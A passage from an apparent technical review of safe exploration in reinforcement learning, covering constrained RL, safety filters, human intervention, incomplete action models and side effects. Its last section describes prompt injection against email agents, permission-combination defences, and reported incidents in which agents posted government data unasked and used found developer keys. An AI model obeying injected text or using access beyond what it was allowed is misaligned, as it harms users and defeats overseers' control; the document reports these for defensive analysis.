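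The number of certified states can't be right as described. A grid of 40 by 40 cells has 1,600 cells, and Murali and colleagues state that a sixth of them were unsafe. Either the grid was larger or the figure counts something other than distinct cells. The difference of one violation is too small to show which method is safer, and SNO-MDP ran with β fixed at 4.1 rather than calculated from the theory. The reduction in computing time is much clearer, and it appeared again in a separate test on artificial grids, where neither method violated a constraint. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that CoLSafe-MDP expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more steps to do so. That trade is worthwhile if computing time is the rover's main constraint, but not if each extra step wears out its wheels.

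## What reduces harm when no safety guarantee is available?

Most safety guarantees for continuous control need a safe starting point and constants that designers rarely know, such as how quickly a score can change. Designers without these can still make collisions rarer, usually by setting a limit on the total harm the agent is allowed to cause.

### A price on harm

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward r and a cost c at every step, and looks for a policy that solves

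maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

E stands for the average over many runs, d is the budget, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The usual method puts a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times the amount by which its cost exceeds the budget. After each batch of trials, the learner updates the price:

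λ ← max(0, λ + α(measured cost − d)),

where α is a step size. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the two-armed robot can sort boxes fast, moving 100 a day with six collisions, or slowly, moving 58 with one collision. Its budget is two collisions a day, the penalty per collision starts at zero and α is 1. The robot works fast for three days because penalties of 0, 4 and 8 boxes per collision are too low to change its choice. The penalty then reaches 12 and the robot slows down. After four slow days the penalty is back at 8, so the robot has another fast day, and this five-day cycle repeats indefinitely. The cycle averages two collisions a day, but every fifth day has six. If a learner changes its policy gradually, its behavior swings less sharply, but the penalty still changes only after harm has happened.

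Achiam and colleagues tried to avoid such swings in 2017 with Constrained Policy Optimization. It keeps each change to the policy small enough to estimate its effect reliably, and picks the best such change that is estimated to stay within the limit. Two years later, researchers at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated obstacle courses for comparing these methods. They found that the simpler Lagrangian methods kept to the limit more reliably than Constrained Policy Optimization, because errors in its estimates added up.

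### What an average hides

A policy can also stay within its budget and still cause rare, severe damage. Suppose the budget is five minutes of repair time a day. One policy knocks the arms together lightly every day, which takes five minutes to correct. Another never knocks them together but cracks a gearbox on one day in a thousand, which takes 4,000 minutes to repair. The second policy averages four minutes a day, so it looks safer. It also has a 90% chance of getting through 100 days of training without a repair, in which case the learner would lower its penalty on repair time to zero. If the budget instead limited a damage signal of 0 or 1, the crack would count the same as a light knock.

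A designer can instead limit the average over the worst 1% of days, which is five minutes for the first policy and 400 for the second. The learner still can't estimate this average until it has encountered a cracked gearbox or something that predicts one.

### COX-Q

Many algorithms need fewer trials because they reuse old data and explore with a different policy from the one they are training. A harm budget that applies only to the policy being trained does not limit harm during exploration. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, ICLR 2026) presents COX-Q, an algorithm that applies the budget to both policies.

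COX-Q explores by shifting each action towards ones that might earn more reward. If the expected safety cost is already over budget, it shifts only in directions that should raise the reward without raising the cost. It also shortens any shift that would take the predicted cost over budget. To avoid underestimating costs, it has several neural networks predict the range of possible costs and discards the lowest predictions.

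In simulated traffic, Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with methods including CAL, which deliberately overestimates harm, and ORAC, which explores optimistically without limiting harm during training. They counted collisions and driving off the road as unsafe events.

| Driving task | Unsafe events in training: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q | Collisions in 2,000 test drives: CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
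| Overtaking | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

CAL caused the least harm during training in all three tasks, but COX-Q's final policy collided less often than CAL's. ORAC's final policy matched COX-Q's on collisions in the overtaking task, partly because 887 of ORAC's 2,000 drives ran out of time. Each method had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little.

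Each collision counted as 10 points against a budget of 0.01, which without discounting would allow one collision in 1,000 drives. COX-Q's best result was six in 1,000. Li and colleagues set the budget this low so that the car would exceed it throughout training and they could see how each method behaved when over budget.

In another set of tasks, where a robot had to reach a goal among scattered obstacles, COX-Q exceeded its cost budget early in training, when the agent knew least. Costs were so rare that it underestimated them at first. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimate, more than the way the agent explores, is the main obstacle in such tasks.

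### Estimating risk before acting

A safety critic is a learned estimate of the chance that an action will lead to harm, now or later. An action filter uses this estimate to replace risky actions before the agent takes them. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, combine the two. Their critic learns a number Q for each action a in each state s, which should satisfy

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

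where c is 1 if the state s violates a constraint and 0 if not, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If Q exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained only to reduce risk, takes over from the policy that is learning the task.

The discount γ determines how early the filter reacts. In the earlier example, an arm slides along a rail towards a parked arm and can no longer avoid a collision once it speeds up at state A. The collision is then four steps away, so a perfect critic gives speeding up a risk of γ⁴. With γ at 0.9, the risk is 0.66, and a filter with a threshold of 0.3 blocks the action. With γ at 0.5, the risk at A is only 0.06, and it doesn't pass 0.3 until state D, where both speeding up and braking cause a collision. But if γ is very high, the estimated risk spreads over so many states that the critic can hardly tell safe ones from unsafe ones.

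The critic needs examples of harm to learn from. If c is 0 in every record, a critic that rates every action as harmless fits the data perfectly. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore staged violations before training began, such as by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a simulated arm had to pull out one block without toppling others, the method worked well with 1,000 recorded steps of this kind but much worse with fewer. Staging the harm lets people control when and how it happens, which is useful if the damage is a toppled block but impractical if training the critic would mean cracking several gearboxes.

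The researchers scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations. *Recovery RL* scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and three times higher on a real surgical robot, over three runs. These ratios exclude the staged violations, though rival methods with a safety critic used the same recordings. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot could not escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest the filter could call a person at that point instead.

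### Learning only from safe behaviour

A filter needs no examples of harm if someone can write down in advance which actions are allowed. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a rule that labels every action in every state as permitted or forbidden. The filter replaces any forbidden action the learner proposes with the nearest permitted one. For example, if the two arms may extend by at most 50 cm in total and the learner proposes 30 cm each, the filter changes this to 25 cm each. The learner also ignores forbidden actions when it estimates future rewards, so it doesn't plan on moves that the filter would replace.

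Cai and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games. In a replay of difficult situations from one game, its median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the next best method. If a filter had enforced the same rule the researchers used to count violations, there would have been none, so the replay must have either run the policy without the filter or counted harm that the rule did not cover. Such a rule, like a mechanical stop, can prevent only the collisions that somebody already knows about.

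Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, start from a policy that stays among safe states and varies its actions enough to be informative. It doesn't have to be good at the task. The agent collects data only with this policy, then learns from the data which of its actions earn the most. The final policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

b(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

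where b is the safe policy's own probability for that action, Q is now the estimated long-run reward, and a larger τ keeps the final policy closer to the safe one. Before using b, the method spreads a small share of the probability evenly over all actions, because the mathematics breaks down if any action has a probability of zero.

So the final policy can still take actions that the safe policy never took. Suppose the safe policy picks evenly among 19 of the robot's commands and never picks the twentieth, and the method spreads 1% of the probability evenly over all 20. If the agent rates all the commands equally, its final policy picks the twentieth once in 2,000 decisions. If it overrates that command by 4.6τ, a mistake it has no data to correct, it picks the command about once in 21 decisions.

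The tests by Lim and colleagues could easily have missed this problem. One was *FrozenLake*, a small grid world with holes in the ice, where untried actions keep a value of zero. Only reaching the goal earns a reward, so zero is the lowest possible value and untried actions never look better than tried ones. In a task where every step loses a point, they might look like the best choice. The other test was balancing a pole on a cart, where the method became too cautious and performed poorly with the least accurate copies of the safe policy.

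### Keeping every training policy within the limit

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim to keep every policy that runs during training within the limit on expected harm, including the slightly altered policies that the learner runs to find out which changes would help. They work on language models, which companies commonly train on human judgments of which answers are better. The safety of intermediate versions matters because a developer may inspect or even release one.

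One log barrier method adds a term to the objective that falls towards minus infinity as the policy approaches the safety limit. When the margin, or distance to the limit, is ten times smaller, the push away from the limit is ten times stronger. Each update can also reduce the margin by at most half, so a margin of 0.4 is at least 0.2 after one update and 0.1 after two, and never reaches zero. The method provably keeps the policy within the limit with high probability, but it requires a starting policy that is known to be safe and a known bound on how sharply the results can change with the policy.

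In a small artificial problem, between 67% and 69% of the policies a Lagrangian method produced during training exceeded the limit. None of the new method's policies exceeded it in ten runs at each of two noise levels. The researchers then trained eight parameters attached to a three-billion-parameter language model. The Lagrangian method exceeded the limit 43.5% of the time and raised a helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.94. The new method stayed within the limit and reached 2.74.

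Chen and colleagues used other models to simulate the human judgments. The direct safety judgments alone come to about 79 million per run (1,024 answers per update × 256 judges per answer × 300 updates), more than any group of people could have supplied. The limit applies to the average answer, so a policy within it can still occasionally give a very harmful one.

The methods compare as follows.

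| Method | Harm during training | Harm from the final policy | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | Can repeatedly exceed the budget | Near the budget on average, if training settles | A cost signal and a budget |
| COX-Q | Held near the budget once its cost estimates are good | Within the budget on average, if the estimates are right | A cost signal and a budget |
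| Recovery RL | Reduced, after some staged harm | Reduced while the filter runs | Recorded examples of harm |
| Guardian | None of the kinds the rule covers | The same, while the filter runs | A rule for every state and action |
| Safe-support Q-learning | None, if the first policy really is safe | Made less likely but not excluded | A varied policy, or data, that stays safe |
| Log-barrier method (Chen and colleagues) | Within the limit on average, with high probability | The same | A safe starting policy, known bounds and very many judgments |

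### Human intervention

A person who recognises danger can supply examples of harmful actions without any harm occurring. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours. The person blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the supervision.

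One outcome in each game counted as a catastrophe: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. Supervised agents never caused a catastrophe in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, while unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each. In *Road Runner*, supervision cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not prevent them all.

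An earlier Blocker for *Road Runner* failed to stop the agent from dying to gain points. Dying at the right moment raised the agent's score because it could then repeat an easy part of the game. After 16 million frames, it learned to do this in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20. A learned filter therefore has to work even when the agent is rewarded for exploiting the filter's mistakes.

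The filter also has to stay on. Agents that received large penalties but were free to act never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, even a fully trained agent attempted about one catastrophe per hundred games, and the attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both learning and random actions. While the agent kept learning, it periodically lost what it had learned about the danger at the bottom of the screen.

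Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as the product of three numbers, which for *Pong* were

0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts ≈ 4.4 hours.

As an agent becomes safer, it attempts fewer catastrophic actions, so collecting examples of them takes longer. In one game, an agent that had already learned to avoid the bottom of the screen attempted a catastrophic action only once in about 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days. For a game in which the agent takes a long time to reach the dangerous places, researchers estimate that collection would take at least a year.

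They used only catastrophes that the person could prevent at the last moment. With the sliding arm, the person would have to step in at state A, four steps before the collision. With the two-armed robot, the person would have to know that extending both arms is dangerous, or at least notice in time that the arms are approaching each other.

People still do most of the work of preventing harm during robot training. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes recent systems in which an operator watches the robot, decides when to take over and performs the correction. One of these systems gives the robot a negative reward when the operator takes over, so if the operator steps in early enough, the robot gets a warning without first causing damage. *UniIntervene++* instead uses a second learning agent to decide when to take over and perform the correction, with a human operator as backup.

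### Demonstrations

A person can also show the robot what to do before it starts. García and Fernández (2012) do this in PI-SRL, short for policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning. The agent first copies a teacher whose behaviour is safe but not very good, and stores each situation with the teacher's action. It then makes small random changes to these actions and keeps the changes that increase its reward. If it reaches a situation too unlike any it has stored, the teacher takes over. Unlike the mentor methods with proofs, PI-SRL relies on the random changes being too small to do harm, but even a small change may do harm when the other arm is close by.

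Like the successful trials in SAM learning, demonstrations don't show which actions would cause harm. Saunders and colleagues add that any difference between the imitating agent and its teacher can produce an unsafe action, and that further training by trial and error can introduce new unsafe actions.

### Simulation

In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals*, Cully and colleagues (2015) used a simulator to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They simulated the robot intact and stored about 13,000 ways of walking, each with its expected speed. They then damaged the real robot in five ways, for example by removing a leg. The robot tried the gait with the highest expected speed, measured its actual speed, and adjusted the expected speeds of similar gaits. It found a gait that worked after a few such trials, in less than two minutes.

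The simulator did not model the damage. The method worked because the stored gaits used the legs in many different ways, so some hardly depended on the broken leg, and because trials on the real robot corrected the simulator's predictions. A bad prediction usually led to only a few seconds of poor walking. The robot chose gaits for their speed, and nothing in the method would have stopped it from testing one that damaged it further. The result is good evidence that simulation can reduce the number of failures, but much weaker evidence that it can reduce damage.

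A simulator can correctly predict whether each command is safe on its own and still be wrong about a combination. Suppose it treats a robot's two arms as perfectly rigid and predicts that they will swing past each other with 6 mm to spare, but a swinging arm actually bends 4 mm towards the other. If an engineer checks the simulator by swinging one arm past the other at rest, they clear each other by 2 mm. If both arms swing, they bend a total of 8 mm and collide. A shared power supply can cause the same problem. If it can deliver 10 amperes and each motor draws 6, either motor works as predicted alone, but with both running the supply may fail and an arm may drop its box.

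The error in the Open Ant's simulator showed up as soon as the real robot tried to walk. An error about a combination of movements is harder to discover because it stays hidden until both arms swing. Such an error does more harm when the simulator misses a real collision than when it predicts a false one. A false prediction only makes the robot lose a useful movement, but a missed collision leads it to treat a movement that will damage it as safe.

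An engineer can vary the simulated bending between, say, 0 and 5 mm and reject any movement that fails at any value in that range. This would expose the collision, but only because the engineer thought to include bending in the simulator. People are even harder to include. Saunders and colleagues point out that nobody can accurately simulate how a person changes strategy in response to a machine, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

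## What does incomplete knowledge of action effects cost?

An action model can be wrong in the same two ways as a simulator. It can permit too much, so that the robot makes plans that fail, or too little, so that the planner rejects plans that would have worked. A model can also leave out something that the robot's actions change. Suppose the two-armed robot scratches the bench by dragging a box across it. If no fact in the model describes the bench's surface, the planner can't predict the scratch, even though the plan reaches its goal exactly as predicted.

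A safe action model avoids failed plans but also rejects more plans that would work, which is why coverage was often low in the experiments described earlier. It does not prevent the scratches, because its guarantee covers only the facts included in the model.

A planner can accept a higher chance of failure when failure does less damage. If a plan saves V minutes when it works and loses C minutes when it fails, it is worth attempting when its chance of working is above C/(V + C). If success saves 20 minutes and failure wastes five, a chance of just over 20% is enough. If failure takes 2,000 minutes to repair, the chance has to be above about 99%. To apply this rule, the planner has to estimate the plan's chance of working.

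### Scoring a plan across possible models

Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, calculate this chance from what the designer is unsure about. The designer lists each command's known preconditions and effects, then lists the possible ones and gives each a weight, the estimated probability that it is real. K possible preconditions and effects give 2^K candidate models, because each may be real or not. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the candidate models in which it reaches the goal.

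Suppose the robot wants to move a box to the far edge of the bench. It plans to push the box there with its left arm and then sweep its right arm across the bench. The designer has made three marks:

- The push may work only if the left wrist is level, and at the moment it is turned.
- The sweep may also carry a box to the far edge.
- The sweep may close the right gripper.

There are eight candidate models. The gripper makes no difference to the goal, so each row of the table covers two of them.

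| Push needs a level wrist | Sweep moves the box | Result | Probability, all weights 0.5 | Probability, wrist weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Push moves the box | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| No | Yes | Push moves the box | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Yes | Yes | Push fails, sweep moves the box | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Yes | No | Box stays where it is | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The plan works in six of the eight models, so its robustness is 0.75 if the models are weighted equally. If the designer is 90% sure that the wrist matters, the robustness falls to 0.55. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, by Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, contains an abstract example with the same structure and scores. If the robot levels its wrist before it pushes, the plan works in all eight models. This takes one extra command, and the robot doesn't have to find out whether the wrist matters.

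These scores assume that the robot can carry on after a failed push. If a failed push would break the arm, only the first two rows count as successes, and the robustness is 0.5 or 0.1. *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models* (Nguyen, 2014) covers both cases, and the stricter one suits a robot that can damage itself when it fails.

The true model is fixed, so a plan with a robustness of 0.55 will either always work or always fail from the same starting state, rather than work 55% of the time. A single attempt therefore shows whether repeating the plan from that state will work.

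To calculate a plan's robustness exactly, the planner has to find the share of candidate models in which the plan succeeds, and 20 marks produce more than a million models. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. No known method solves it efficiently in every case.

Their first planner treats each mark as a hidden fact about the starting state and passes the problem to an existing planner for uncertain starting states. In one test, robots from up to five manufacturers had to load heavy containers, and each manufacturer's robots had a 70% chance of being unable to lift them. A plan that tries robots from k manufacturers therefore has a robustness of 1 − 0.7^k. With all five manufacturers available, the planner took about four minutes to find a 48-command plan for a robustness target of 0.3, and about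 nine minutes to find a 66-command plan for a target of 0.4. The second plan used robots from all five manufacturers, although two manufacturers would have given a robustness of 0.51.

A later planner, PISA, handles much larger problems by estimating robustness instead of calculating it each time. It lists conditions that must all hold for a plan to succeed, and each condition holds if at least one of several marks turns out favourably. Suppose the conditions are "A or B" and "A or C", and A, B and C each have a probability of 0.5. Each condition then has a probability of 0.75. Multiplying these gives a lower limit of 0.56, because learning that one condition holds never makes the other less likely. The probability of the least likely condition gives an upper limit, here 0.75. The exact probability is 0.625. PISA calculates the exact figure only for a complete plan whose upper limit is higher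 than the robustness of the best plan found so far.

Nguyen tested PISA in six standard planning domains. He made 215 incomplete versions of each and set ten problems in every version, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. A seventh domain added 300 problems. PISA outperformed DeFault, an earlier planner for incomplete models, on robustness and planning time in most of the domains. Every mark in these tests had a weight of 0.5, the only value DeFault accepts.

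The score can be wrong when the marks are related. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the marks are independent, since describing how they are related would require much more from the designer. Suppose the designer marks "the right arm can't extend while the left is out" and "the left arm can't extend while the right is out", each with a weight of 0.5. A plan that tries one order and then the other as a backup gets a score of 0.75. But if both marks depend on whether the arms have room to pass, either both are real or neither is, so the backup adds nothing and the score should be 0.5.

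The method also assumes that the true model is one of the candidates, so it ignores anything the designer didn't mark. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) reduces this reliance on the designer's marks by generating weighted candidate models from examples. It then searches for the plan most likely to reach the goal by lowering the required probability of success until it finds a plan.

### Side effects outside the model

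Designers can't mark a harm as off-limits if they didn't anticipate it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, trace such side effects to what the agent's model leaves out. Their main example is a self-driving car that drives through puddles at full speed and splashes pedestrians. If the car's model covers only travel time, traffic rules and collisions, driving fast through puddles is the best choice.

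They give three reasons why an agent may not know about a side effect. Designers find it hard to think of every side effect in advance. The agent may also work in a setting unlike the one where its designers tested it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked up the hair of a woman who was sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia. Finally, people mind different side effects, and designers can't easily predict which.

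Saisubramanian and colleagues also distinguish between observing an effect and recognising it as harmful. A robot with a good camera may record the scratch on the bench without having a reason to avoid making another, so better sensors alone would not solve the problem.

Not knowing an action's effects can keep an agent from taking a useful action, much as if it had rejected a plan. In one reported case, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls standing in the road because their instructions were not to hit obstacles. The cars didn't know that the birds would move if the cars edged forward. Engineers later added this knowledge.

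Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that learning the action model from data could make side effects more common. A person who writes both the model and the goal has to think about what the actions change, but someone who sets a goal for a learned model may not know which facts it contains, or may expect the planner to apply common sense. However, a learned model with a large vocabulary may include facts the goal doesn't mention. A planner can then prefer plans that change fewer facts, although this also discourages harmless and useful changes.

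### Learning about side effects from people

An agent can learn about side effects by asking for feedback. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), the agent uses feedback to learn to predict a penalty for each action in each state, then plans again. The designer sets a slack, which is how much worse the agent may do at its task in order to avoid side effects. The agent then picks the policy with the lowest expected penalty within that slack.

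If the fastest way to push a box takes 20 steps but crosses a rug, and the fastest way round the rug takes 23, the agent needs a slack of three steps to avoid the rug. In the problems that Saisubramanian and colleagues tested, the slack needed to avoid all side effects was typically no more than 15% of the task's expected cost. If every route crosses the rug, no amount of slack is enough, and the agent can only reduce the damage.

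The researchers compared several kinds of feedback in simulated box-pushing and driving tasks. Corrections, where a person watches the agent and replaces each bad action, needed the fewest samples but required constant attention. Asking a person to approve or reject randomly chosen actions reduced side effects considerably after 500 questions. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but the agent still caused some avoidable side effects, even after more demonstrations. The demonstrations gave no information about places the demonstrator never went, and the agent treated every difference between its policy and the demonstration as harmful.

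All the methods did worse when the agent's state lacked the relevant fact. The agent received feedback that pushing the box was sometimes acceptable and sometimes not, but it couldn't tell the two situations apart without information about the floor surface. For such cases, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that a person change the surroundings instead, for instance by removing the rug.

The feedback method could protect the bench from scratches, but it isn't suitable for preventing serious harm, such as injury to a technician, because it puts completing the task ahead of avoiding side effects. It also assumes that each side effect occurs immediately, and every time the agent takes a given action in a given state.

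*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the agent choose which states to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. The agent groups similar states and asks more often in groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It favours kinds of feedback that people are likely to give and that take little effort. In four simulated domains, its penalties were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives.

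Avoiding side effects raised the cost of completing the tasks. The table gives the average cost for two tasks in which the agent could not fully avoid side effects.

| Task | Agent that ignores side effects | Agent that learns from feedback | Agent with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a city with grass and puddles | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Crossing a room with vases | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |

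In the room with vases, the learning agent's cost was 75% higher than that of the agent that ignored side effects. Most of this increase came from avoiding the vases, since an agent with full knowledge still had a 51% higher cost. Imperfect knowledge may account for the remaining 8.5 points of cost, but this is uncertain because the full-knowledge figure has a standard error of 6.7. Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their method doesn't substantially affect performance, which is hard to reconcile with a 75% increase. They used simulated or previously recorded feedback and assumed that people's answers are always correct. They plan to test these assumptions with real users.

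### When is another trial worth its risk?

If nobody knows whether two actions are safe together, a robot can learn this only by trying them. Suppose the robot could save 10 minutes per run by swinging both arms at once, but there is a 2% chance that the arms will hit each other. Repairs would then take 1,000 minutes. One trial is enough to find out, because if the arms clear each other once, they always will.

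The trial has an expected cost of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 minutes. There is a 98% chance that the shortcut is harmless and saves 10 minutes on every later run, so the expected saving is 9.8 minutes per later run. The trial therefore pays off on average from the third later run, since two save only 19.6 minutes. In general, if the probability of harm is p, its cost is H and the saving per run is s, the number of later runs n has to satisfy

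n > pH / ((1 − p)s).

If a collision would mean a loss of 100,000 minutes, the right-hand side is about 204.1, so the trial is worthwhile if at least 205 runs follow it. This calculation excludes any time saved during the trial itself.

By the same reasoning, asking a person is better than running a trial whenever asking takes less time than pH, because a reliable answer brings the same later savings without the expected harm. The limit is 20 minutes of an engineer's time for the less harmful collision and 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, for the more harmful one. If a trial is the only option, the robot can still reduce H, for example by swinging its arms slowly at first, provided that a slow swing tests the same thing.

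### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation depends heavily on one trial being enough to show whether the shortcut is safe. Suppose instead that the arms have a 2% chance of colliding on every run because their timing varies. Each use of the shortcut then loses 20 minutes on average to collisions and saves at most 10, so the robot should never use it, no matter how many runs remain. A trial also can't show whether the shortcut is safe if the robot can't detect the harm, such as a scratch on the bench.

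The 2% may itself be a guess. That uncertainty doesn't change the answer for a single trial if the average is right. For example, if the designer thinks 0.2% and 3.8% are equally likely, the average is still 2%. But a wrong average can change the answer a great deal.

| Probability of harm | Later runs needed if harm costs 1,000 minutes | Later runs needed if harm costs 100,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
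| 0.2% | 1 | 21 |
| 2% | 3 | 205 |
| 10% | 12 | 1,112 |

Experience narrows this range only slowly. By the rule for clean trials described earlier, a designer would need 149 harmless trials of comparable shortcuts to be 95% confident that the probability of harm is below 2%. After 29, the upper limit would still be almost 10%. A cautious designer could use this limit in the formula, but would then reject many harmless shortcuts.

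The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Suppose a collision causes a total loss of 100,000 minutes, mostly because it injures a technician, and the robot's owner bears only 1,000 of them. The trial is then worthwhile for the owner if at least three runs follow it, whereas counting the full loss raises that minimum to 205. Even with 205 runs, the technician takes the risk and the owner gets the savings. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, argue that an agent has to consider effects on others explicitly, because a reward for preserving its own abilities doesn't cover them. Klassen and colleagues describe planners that do this by counting how many goals a plan prevents others from reaching. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil that blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon, and its plan is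 better if it cleans up a few patches on its way.

Expected value treats a 2% chance of losing 100,000 minutes as equal to a certain loss of 2,000. That is reasonable for a company with a thousand robots, because the time the others save can make up for an occasional wreck, but much less so for someone whose only robot would be destroyed. If that robot tries 50 shortcuts, each with an independent 2% chance of destroying it, it has only a 36% chance of surviving them all, even if each shortcut seemed worth trying based on its expected value.

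The owner could include the value of all the robot's future work in H, but some losses, such as a death, may be too serious to accept for any benefit. If H is infinite, no number of later runs justifies a trial. The owner could instead limit the total risk. A 5% limit on the chance of losing the robot allows two such trials, because a third would raise the chance to 5.9%. The robot should use both trials on the shortcuts that would save the most time over all its later runs.

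## Do software agents face the same problem?

A software agent built on a language model also learns by trying actions whose effects it doesn't fully know. It acts through tool calls, which are written requests for another program to do something, such as search the web, run code or send an email. The program returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next call. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt at a task, and that score is the agent's reward. The model may earn the reward in a way its trainers did not intend, such as by cheating or doing something harmful (Fortune, 2026).

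### Trials in a sandbox

Developers usually run these trials in a sandbox. In an August 2026 account of a security incident, OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that limit what code a model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. If an agent deletes every file in its sandbox, the developer can discard that virtual computer and start a new copy, which isn't possible when the two-armed robot cracks a gearbox.

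Sandboxes also make very large numbers of trials possible. *New prompt injection papers* (2025), a newsletter by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes the company Cursor as saying that it had to run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once to teach a coding model to use its tools.

Deleting the files is harmless only because they are copies. The same command on a company's real server could destroy years of work, and the agent might receive the same reply in both cases. The state therefore includes whether the sandbox is sealed, which the agent may not be able to observe. A sandbox can also hide harm, as a simulator can. If its email tool only stores messages and returns "sent", the agent can send a thousand insulting emails without learning that they would upset real recipients.

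### Permissions that are harmful together

Suppose an assistant can read its user's emails and send replies. An attacker emails it an instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages, and the assistant obeys. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the text they are processing.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison identifies three permissions that together make this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The attacker's text carries the instruction to steal the data, and removing any one of the three permissions prevents the theft. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found such attacks since 2023. The companies usually fixed the problem by blocking the way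 out, which leaves the other two permissions in place.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the third permission to include any action that changes something, such as making a payment. It allows an agent at most two of the three permissions in one session, unless a person supervises the agent or it is checked in some other reliable way. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. The last column of the table adds examples of harm that could still occur.

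| Permitted pair | Meta's example | Restriction on the third permission | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text and private data | Travel assistant | A person confirms every booking | The person approves a bad booking without reading it |
| Untrusted text and outside actions | Web research assistant | The browser holds no private data from earlier sessions | A web page gets the agent to post something harmful |
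| Private systems and outside actions | Internal coding agent | The agent reads only text from trusted authors | The agent breaks a working system by mistake |

The rule saves a great deal of testing. An agent with twenty tools has 1,140 possible sets of three, but the designer needs only 60 yes-or-no labels, one for each pairing of a tool and a permission. The labels have to be right, though, and Willison points out that even a tool that only loads an image from a web address can send data out. A single tool can also have all three permissions, as he found with one for the code-hosting site GitHub, so counting tools isn't enough.

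The order of actions also matters. Meta would allow an agent to browse the web and then open private files, provided that it loses the ability to communicate before opening them. It must not regain that ability in the same session, because its working text would still contain both the attacker's instruction and the private data.

### Combinations that no one listed

A fixed list protects against the combinations on it and any larger sets that contain them. The Rule of Two doesn't show that smaller sets are safe. Shortly after praising the rule, Willison added a correction that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. He noted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

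One of the incidents in 2026 involved a similar pair of permissions and no reported attacker. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that found public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, though nobody had asked them to post it. Reading the information was harmless and an agent may have good reasons to post things, so a designer would have had to anticipate this particular use of the two permissions together.

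Agents can also gain permissions during a task. In another of these incidents, agents found developer keys for a Department of Education service and used them to request data, but obtained only public information. If the designer's list covers only the tools supplied at the start, it is out of date as soon as the agent finds a key. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to check each action separately, because a valid credential does not establish which actions the agent is authorised to take.

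Two agents can jointly complete a forbidden combination. Suppose one can read untrusted text and private files, while another can only send messages. Each obeys the Rule of Two, but if the first can pass text to the second, together they have all three permissions. The designer would have to apply the rule to the pair, which requires knowing that they can communicate.

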